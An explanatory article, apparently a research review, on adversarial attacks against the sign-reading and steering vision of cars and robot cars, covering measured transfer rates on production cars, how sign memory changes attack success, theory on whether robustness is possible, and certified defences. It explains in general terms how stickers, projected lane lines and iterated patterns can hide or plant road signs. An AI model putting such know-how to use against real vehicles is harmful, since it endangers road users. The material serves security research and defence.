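All the cars read the unaltered signs every time, and in 28 of the 30 combinations they also read the altered sign every time. In the other two combinations, the altered pattern hid the stop sign in all three runs from Car 2, the car that read both kinds of sign. These were two of the six patterns tested on its stop-sign function. The attacks therefore succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other models.

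The drop is real, but the two percentages measure different things, because the papers mostly counted frames and the car tests counted whole approaches. Three runs per combination is also very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. The 84 failures across the 28 combinations are much stronger evidence than the three in any one combination, and they show that these patterns rarely work on cars they weren't designed for.

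Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, as if each brand used one system in all its models.

The result for Car 2 is hard to dismiss, even though it makes up a small share of the tests. One of the two patterns was the sticker attack from Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred in only 18.9% of frames in the original outdoor tests. Car 2, a production car from a leading brand, was easier to fool with these stickers than the research model had been. The attack that had transferred best in its own paper, at 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

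### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for the reason for so many failures, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, then hid it and waited for up to a minute. When they drove the car past where the sign had been, three of the four cars behaved in every run as if it were still there, even when the sign had been visible for one second and hidden for 60. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it after about three seconds.

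In what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation, the car stores a detected sign and its location until it has passed that point, however long that takes. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose there are *n* such moments and they are independent. If a hiding attack works with probability *p* at each moment, and an appearing attack with probability *q*, their chances of success over the whole approach are

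$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-q)^{n}$$

The appearing attack fails every time with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Over 20 moments, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment works at all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance at each moment works at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

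| Independent moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each | Hiding attack, 99% at each | Appearing attack, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 88% |

A car's memory of signs reverses part of the attacker's usual advantage. If an attacker tries to hide a sign, the car has to detect it only once during the approach, although it has to reject a false sign every time.

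In practice, an attack's success rate changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into *n* equal stretches, measure the rate *f* in each, and calculate

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here *d* is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is how long it needs to see a sign before storing it. Each stretch is *d*/*n* long and the car covers *vt* in time *t*, so the exponent is the number of intervals of length *t* in a stretch. A single stretch where the attack works badly can make the whole product small.

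In the white-box tests that Wang and colleagues rescored, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average within 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph, the formula gives the stickers an overall success rate of 15% if the car needs a second to store a sign, and 2% if it needs half a second. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact time for any of these cars, so Wang and colleagues averaged over many possible times and three speeds, which gave the stickers a success rate of 6.6%. The rate for a second hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and for a third from 47.5% to 5.2%.

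For false signs, the correction goes the other way. When the researchers applied one earlier study's appearing attack to six models it wasn't designed for, its corrected success rate was 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the same study's hiding attack. This fits with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose false-sign posters worked well on two production cars. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, so the later successes weren't left over from the first.

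### When the moments are not independent

The formulas assume that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next, which is rarely true on a road. If stickers fool a camera from 20 metres away, they will probably fool it from 19 metres, because the picture has hardly changed. In the extreme case, an attack either works for the whole approach or doesn't work at all. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at any one moment would then succeed on 90% of approaches, however many moments each included, and an appearing attack with a 10% chance would succeed on 10%.

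For real cars, the chance of success is probably somewhere in between, but the range is wide. Over 20 moments, it runs from 12% to 90% for the hiding attack and from 10% to 88% for the appearing attack. When successes tend to come together, the formulas underestimate the chance of hiding a sign and overestimate the chance of planting a false one.

Car 2 stored the stop signs it detected, yet two patterns hid the sign from it in all three runs. The researchers started about 50 metres away and drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car park roof, so each approach took about 22 seconds. If each second had given the car an independent chance to store the sign, the attack would have needed a success rate of about 99% per second to have an even chance of working on all three approaches. More likely, the two patterns exploited a weakness that hardly depended on distance.

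Some of the 28 patterns that failed at this low speed might have worked at ordinary speeds. At 30 mph, a car covers 50 metres in less than four seconds. If a hiding attack had a 90% chance of working in each second, independently of the others, it would have about a 10% chance of working for all of 22 seconds and about a 66% chance of working for all of four.

Memory can't explain all the failures anyway, as the results for each function show.

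| Function | Remembers signs? | Patterns that hid the sign, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 |

Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted every pattern. Its detector may simply have differed too much from the two substitutes.

### Small cars driving under attack

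None of the tests on the four production cars measured whether the car would brake or steer differently. Researchers can measure movement more safely with small robot cars, and Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, did so in closed-loop tests. In a closed loop, the model's output moves the car, and the movement changes what the camera sees next. (In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by contrast, models processed live data from a real vehicle but did not control it.)

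The researchers' main test car was a wheeled robot travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network used images of the track from one camera to pick a point to steer towards. Each run had five seconds of normal driving, then eight seconds under attack, and the researchers ran each attack ten times.

| Attack | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 |
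| One-step change to the camera picture | 0.272 |
| Many-step change to the camera picture | 0.419 |
| Steering command replaced after the model | 0.723 |

The projected lines are the only attack here that someone could carry out from outside the car. They made the steering deviate about 15 times as much as in normal driving. The other attacks assume an intruder already has access to the car's software. Such an intruder hardly needs adversarial examples, since replacing the steering command had the largest average effect. The many-step attack also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, because the car's own computer had to calculate it, so some of the deviation it caused may come from delay.

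The experiment shows that a perception error can affect how a vehicle drives when nothing checks for the error first. It is weak evidence about production cars because the robot had one camera and no second sensor to check it against, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a physical set-up that the original argument about moving cameras does not cover. A small robot car follows another vehicle that has a phone screen on its back, and the screen shows patches intended to lead the follower along a route the attacker chooses. A road sign is in view for only a few seconds, from constantly changing distances, whereas the screen can stay in view at much the same distance for as long as the two vehicles drive together.

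### An attacker with the same car

The tests on production cars show that a hiding pattern computed on a research model is unlikely to work on a car chosen at random. This is narrower than the claim that a whole car resists attack. An attacker targeting one type of car can do better by buying or renting one, trying many patterns and keeping the one that works. For someone attacking Car 2's stop-sign function, the relevant result is that two of the first six patterns worked, not 6.67%.

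No one has reported trying attacks designed around a production car's braking distance and memory, either. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that others had already shown to transfer between models, which excluded the redesigned attack from the 2023 simulation. In that simulation, designing the attack for the whole system raised its success rate from zero to about 70%. The gain would probably be smaller against a car whose software the attacker can't inspect.

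The makers don't publish how their systems work, so outsiders can't say which part of a car defeated an attack. Wang and colleagues could rule out maps, because no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. They also found nothing in the brands' manuals or websites to suggest that the tested systems combine the camera with other sources to read signs. That leaves the detector, the memory and whatever rules determine when the car displays a sign. A software update could change any of these, making the car easier or harder to fool.

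Makers also face a trade-off in designing the memory. If a car has to see a sign for longer before storing it, it is less likely to store a false sign shown briefly, but an attack that hides a real sign has to work for less of the time. When a sign is misread, as with McAfee's taped speed limit, a car that keeps its first reading could store the wrong limit from far away and ignore the right one close up. A car that keeps its last reading would correct itself if the tape stopped working at short range. Wang and colleagues didn't test which reading the four cars keep.

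## Is the weakness mathematically unavoidable?

A car with good memory and other checks can survive some errors by its vision model, but a model that resisted attack would make fewer of them. Whether such a model can exist is partly a mathematical question. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is easy to fool:

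- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- The data would be enough, but the computation would take too long.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Mathematicians have proved theorems that support each of the first three, but only for simplified data, so much of the argument is about how closely real photographs resemble that data.

### Many small pushes

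Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to how people design networks. They assume that a network behaves much like a linear model near any given picture, so tiny changes to many pixels add up. In a picture with *n* pixel values, an attacker would then do about √*n* times as much damage as random noise of the same strength.

For a picture with 150,528 values, √*n* is about 388. With weights of size 0.001 and the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, the attacker moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, while random noise moves it by about 0.012. If a logistic model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, the attack cuts that to about 7%, and the noise leaves it at 90%.

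But *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the size of the shift matters only relative to the picture's distance from the boundary between labels. If the same model had started at 99.9% confidence, the attack would have left it at 90%. Real networks also aren't linear over the distance that an attack covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than a line in a random direction does.

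Even if the linear argument is right, the weakness may still be avoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough deep network can represent any function, including one whose output stays constant around every training picture, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

### The geometry of many dimensions

Other researchers attribute the weakness to the high-dimensional space that images occupy. On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point you choose as the pole, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors form a cap around the pole that covers just 1% of the surface, the cap stretches almost to the equator, so its edge is close to most other points. A cap is the best case for the defender, because an error region of the same size but any other shape is closer to the other points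 on average.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied it with an artificial task, telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They proved that for any model with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

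$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The top of the fraction is the number of standard deviations above the average beyond which a share μ of a bell curve lies. For an error rate of 1%, it is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions. For one error in a million, it is 4.75, which gives 0.21, so a model would have to make ten thousand times fewer errors to double the distance.

A model with no errors escapes this bound, and a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. Real pictures also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so its errors were much closer than geometry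 required.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that covers every classifier, whatever its error rate. If every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, all possible pictures form a cube with *n* dimensions. Take a class whose label the model gives to at most half of the cube. Let *U* be the highest density of that class's pictures anywhere, compared with pictures spread evenly over the cube. The model then misclassifies a random picture from the class, or an attacker can make it do so with a change of overall length ε, with a probability of at least

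$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The proof starts from the pictures with other labels, which fill at least half of the cube. If you extend that region by ε in every direction, it covers nearly all the rest of the cube, and pictures are safe only in the small part that remains. The fraction in the formula is the largest volume this part can have, and the part can hold at most *U* times that fraction of the class's pictures.

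If the pictures are evenly spread (*U* = 1), an attacker who can make a change of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.97% of them. For pictures with 150,528 values, that change is tiny, because the cube containing them has a diagonal of 388. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2, and at that length the guarantee holds until *U* reaches about 10^406.

But density multiplies from one pixel value to the next, so *U* can become enormous. If half of the values always lay within a tenth of the scale of a neighbouring value, *U* would be at least 5^75,264, or about 10^52,600, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Photographs are at least roughly like this, because neighbouring pixels usually match. If the budget limits the change to each value instead of the overall length of the change, the guarantee is nearly useless even for evenly spread pictures, and Shafahi and colleagues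 showed that nobody can improve it much.

They also tested whether larger pictures are harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a square block, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's width. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, but adversarially trained ones followed the theory, so the ordinary networks' growing weakness came from how they were trained. Variety mattered more than size, since enlarged digits with 3,136 values were much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. More pixels therefore don't automatically make a car camera easier to fool, though streets are far more varied than digits.

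Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the pictures, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. Recent theory hasn't shown that they are inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes proofs under two definitions of an adversarial example, one that counts any change of output and one that requires the model to be wrong about the altered picture. Both kinds of proof assume that the data is suitably spread out.

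Some newer proofs concern the networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random settings, before any training. Such results suggest that a designer can't expect a network to be robust without extra work. They don't limit what adversarial training can achieve, because it changes those settings.

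Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the geometry of trained networks. They started with images of random noise and adjusted them along the gradient until a network assigned at least 90% probability to a class such as "cat". By one measure, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this dimension fell, but even in the most robust networks it remained far higher than for photographs.

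This would give designers a target, and photographs suggest the target is reachable. But the comparison is uneven, because pictures that start as noise probably keep much of it, which raises their measured dimension, and because the photographs are used to represent everything a person would recognise as a cat.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A robust model might exist but be less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which a robust model has to be less accurate. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number *d* of weak clues, which are random numbers whose average is shifted very slightly towards the label.

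Suppose each of 10,000 weak clues leans toward the right answer by 0.03 and varies randomly by about 1. A model that averages them is still right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06 in the opposite direction, the lean reverses and the same model is wrong more than 99% of the time. This shift barely changes the strong clue, which is always 1 or −1.

A cleverer model can't avoid this trade-off between accuracy in normal use and accuracy under attack. Some inputs have a strong clue that points to +1 and weak clues that point to −1. In normal use, these inputs come from the 5% of −1 cases whose strong clue is misleading. Under attack, they come from the 95% of +1 cases whose strong clue is correct. The model can't distinguish the two situations, and the attacker produces such inputs 19 times as often as they occur naturally. A model that gets a share δ of normal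 inputs wrong therefore has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. That limit is 19% for a model with 99% accuracy in normal use, and 76% for one with 96%. A model that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate both in normal use and under attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack changes what the input is, as painting a yield symbol over a stop sign would. In the example with 10,000 clues, the odds are more than three million to one that a typical altered input belongs to the other label.

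*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that real pictures from different classes rarely lie very close together, and that the standard test sets seem to contain no such pairs. A model could therefore be both accurate and robust on those sets. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Today's robust models may be less accurate because of how they are trained.

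### Patterns that people do not use

The artificial task would still matter if photographs contained something like its weak clues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found strong evidence that they do. In that paper, a feature is any number *f*(*x*) computed from a picture *x*. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust.

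To test whether such features help with real photographs, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They put the altered photograph into a new training set with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
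4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
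| Altered photographs, every class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible objects would have labelled every dog as the next class and got nearly everything wrong. The networks must have learned from the alterations, so the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. This would also explain transfer attacks, since different networks trained on the same kind of data would learn the same patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabelled set were easier to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

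In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 photographs to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network resisted 21.9% of attacks of overall length 0.5. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original photographs resisted none, and an adversarially trained network resisted 70.9%. So the choice of data accounts for some of the weakness, but removing the unwanted features this way protects a network much less than adversarial training does.

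The relabelling experiment shows that attacks can use real patterns, but not that all attacks do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the patterns should be called useful features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so changing one also changes others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only whether adversarial training affects superposition. They write that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial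 examples.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a robust model has to ignore information that helps with ordinary pictures. It could still be very accurate if the features people can see are enough for the task. They clearly are for stop signs, which road authorities design for people to read.

### The price in data

A model that ignores some of the information in each picture should also need more pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a task with two overlapping clouds of points in *d* dimensions, one for each label. A single example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy, but any algorithm needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√*d* to do so robustly.

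The reason is that a model that learns from one example copies that example's random noise into its weights. On new points the effects of the noise mostly cancel, but an attacker can change every input value in the direction that makes these effects add up. Averaging *k* examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √*k*, and it takes on the order of √*d* examples, where *d* is the number of input values, to shrink it enough that the attacker gains little from it.

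√*d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a picture with 150,528 values, so a model would need about seven times as many examples for the larger picture. That is demanding but feasible, particularly now that researchers train on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures. The requirement also depends on the data. If every pixel is close to black or white, a model can round each value before classifying the picture, which removes small changes and most of the need for extra examples. This may be why handwritten digits were much easier to defend than photographs.

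### The price in computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. They proved that, under a standard assumption about the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. But their method may have to search through an exponential number of candidates.

They then constructed a task for which a very common type of learning method cannot avoid such a search. A simple linear model learns the task easily but is not robust. A robust classifier exists, but it depends on a few hidden directions in which the data look almost exactly like random noise. Their proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, as the usual methods for training neural networks do. To find a robust classifier, such an algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

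Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened both halves of the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their new task, the robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, and learning that classifier is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

If learning a robust classifier took exponential time, it would be impossible in practice. But both tasks were designed to hide the robust answer, much as a cipher hides a message, and nobody has shown that photographs hide it in a similar way. Ilyas and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind add a faint signal that reveals the label, which makes the non-robust answer so easy to learn.

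### The price in model size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a robust network has to be. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a network with *p* settings that closely fits *n* training examples with *d* values each, they proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

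$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting *n* examples takes about *n* settings, but fitting them smoothly takes about *n* × *d*. The proof assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that a smooth function has nearly the same output over most of the data. The chance that any one smooth function matches all *n* labels is then at most about *e*^(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* settings can represent roughly *e*^*p* different functions, so *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*² for one of them to fit.

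They also made a rough estimate for real pictures, which they called "highly speculative". They used a smaller effective *d* because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For handwritten digits, the law then requires 1 million to 10 million settings. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 settings and kept rising until about 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 billion to 100 billion settings, at a time when robust networks had at most about 1 billion.

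This is the most hopeful of the theorems, because engineers know how to build larger networks. A larger network may not even be necessary, because the law doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the randomness in the labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about smooth functions and finds that about *n* settings may then be enough.

The law also applies to training examples, while robust accuracy is measured on new pictures. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for data of any shape, but the smallest possible *L* in its main result grows only as *n* to the power 1/*d*. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 values each, that power is about 1.004, so the result hardly restricts a network.

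### Human vision and what would settle the question

Only the geometric theorems and the trade-off theorem rule out a model that is both accurate and robust, and they depend on assumptions about data that photographs don't seem to meet. The other theorems show that robustness can require more data, a larger model or more computation. The required data and model size seem feasible, but the required computation would be prohibitive if photographs resembled the tasks that Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

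Human vision is the best evidence that mathematics doesn't rule out robust classifiers in general. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to every way of labelling pictures, including a person's. If its conditions held for photographs, small changes to most of them would make people see a different object. The changes that fool networks don't have this effect on people, and Bubeck and colleagues cite human robustness as evidence that robust classifiers exist.

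But nobody can calculate a gradient through a person's brain, so researchers have mostly tested people on changes designed to fool networks. Salvatore and colleagues claim only that the attacks that fool networks don't fool people. People are also less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may be because people ignore brittle clues. And even if a brain can do the task, engineers may not be able to train a network to do it at a reasonable cost.

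Proving that the weakness is unavoidable would require a theorem based on measured properties of real photographs. The theorem would have to show that alterations within the usual size limit can make any classifier mislabel a large share of those photographs, counting only altered pictures that people still label correctly. Shafahi and colleagues think the exact properties of real photographs are impossible to know, so such a theorem may never be proved.

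A single network could show that the weakness is avoidable for small photographs. Robust accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10, again leaving out pictures whose true class the attack had changed, would be enough if it were proven or held up under years of adaptive attacks. Today's best network reaches roughly 80% by that measure. A robust ImageNet network with 100 billion parameters, a size language models reached years ago, would test Bubeck and Sellke's estimate directly.

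## Can a defence be proved instead of tested?

Even if robust models are possible, tests can't quite show that a designer has built one, because they give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right with such a proof, and this is a lower limit on robust accuracy. No attack within the stated limit can push accuracy below it, even if the attack is new and the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe such proofs as an escape from the "cat-and-mouse game" of defences that attackers later break, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

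Suppose a network gets 70% of pictures right under the best known attacks and has a certified accuracy of 50%. Its true robust accuracy is somewhere between the two. The gap exists partly because most proof methods sometimes fail to certify a picture that no attack could make the network get wrong. Exact methods don't have this problem, but in 2019 they worked only for networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, too few for a task like ImageNet.

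### Adding noise and taking a vote

Cohen and colleagues got round this by not analysing the network at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture, add different random noise to each, and run the network on all of them. The noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Output the label that wins the most votes.
3. Calculate how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change the winner.

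The last step works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the original in the space of all possible pictures. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the whole cloud shifts by the same small amount and mostly overlaps its old position. The network therefore classifies much the same noisy pictures as before, so the vote can't change much.

To find out how much it can change, imagine the worst possible network that would still have produced the original vote. Take the case of two labels, with the correct one winning a share *p*. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the labels and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. After a change of overall length δ, the correct label still wins at least this share of the vote:

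$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The share stays above one half as long as δ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). For any number of labels, with vote shares *p*₁ for the winner and *p*₂ for the runner-up, no change shorter than *R* can alter the result:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

If the noise is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the vote shares are 90% and 10%, then *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, because those shares correspond to 1.28 standard deviations above and below the average. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.5, the correct label keeps at least 61% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can get a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

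The formula requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size. But the network has to recognise very noisy pictures, and training it to do so lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures against changes of length 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. They certified 37% at length 1 and 12% at length 3.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but for 12% of pictures the vote was too close to give a label. An attacker could also try to cause a near tie to stop the model from giving a label.

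### How little the certificate allows

A radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 150,528 values can move by 0.64 / √150,528 = 0.0017, which is 0.42 of one brightness level out of 255. The ImageNet leaderboard allows 4 levels per value, so the whole change can have a length of up to about 6.1.

A sticker is much further outside the limit. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the 7,500 colour values by 0.5, the length of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is nearly 70 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore gives no protection against the attacks that matter most on a road.

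More recent work has made certificates of this kind faster and more certain, but not much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose Lipschitz constant, or steepest rate of change, is known. If the gap between the top two scores is 0.5 and the constant for that gap is 1, no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can alter the label. A good value for the constant is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies the constants of all the layers, but 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give more than 3,300, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues use only operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations and shifts, so the constant stays at 1 however many layers they add. The certificate then needs one run of the network instead of 100,000, and it cannot be wrong.

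| Dataset | Length of change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

These are the best results for this type of certificate, but it sacrifices a lot of accuracy. Randomised smoothing had already certified 37% at length 1 on ImageNet in 2019, though with a small chance of error. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard average 76.4% in tests at length 0.5. Doubling the size of the network from 1 billion to 2 billion settings added only about one percentage point on ImageNet.

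Smoothing has also become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies pictures nearly ten times as fast. If the 110 seconds from 2019 shrank by that much, each certificate would still take a car about 11 seconds.

### Covering up the patch

A sticker changes a small part of the picture a lot, so a certificate against stickers needs a limit on the area changed instead of the change in brightness. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the attacker adds one square patch, of any pattern and in any position, covering at most 2% of the picture. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 32 by 32 pixels.

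If the defender knew where the patch was, they could cover it with a blank square and classify the rest. PatchCleanser instead tries 36 blank squares, called masks, in a 6 by 6 grid. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts 33 pixels after the one before, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence then chooses a label as follows:

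1. It classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each masked picture whose label is in the minority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

To certify a test picture, the defender checks that the network labels the unaltered version correctly under every possible pair of masks, a total of 666 combinations counting single masks. If all 666 labels are correct, no patch within the limit can make the defence output a wrong label.

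The proof works because once a mask hides the patch, the masked picture is identical to the unaltered picture with the same mask, and the defender has already checked that the network labels that version correctly. At least one of the 36 first-round labels is therefore correct, so they can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because its first mask must have left some of the patch visible, and when a second mask hides the patch, the label changes to the correct one. If the correct label is in the minority, the picture whose first mask hides the patch keeps that label under every second mask, so the defence outputs it.

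On ImageNet, Xiang and his colleagues certified 62.1% of pictures this way, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the same network without the defence. Each picture took 672 milliseconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from networks that can't recognise an object behind two masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the masking procedure and changes the network's training. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the best earlier result for transformers, a common type of network, at 64.9%. They report 75.5% for their own method, which uses a single round of masks and hides every possible patch position six times.

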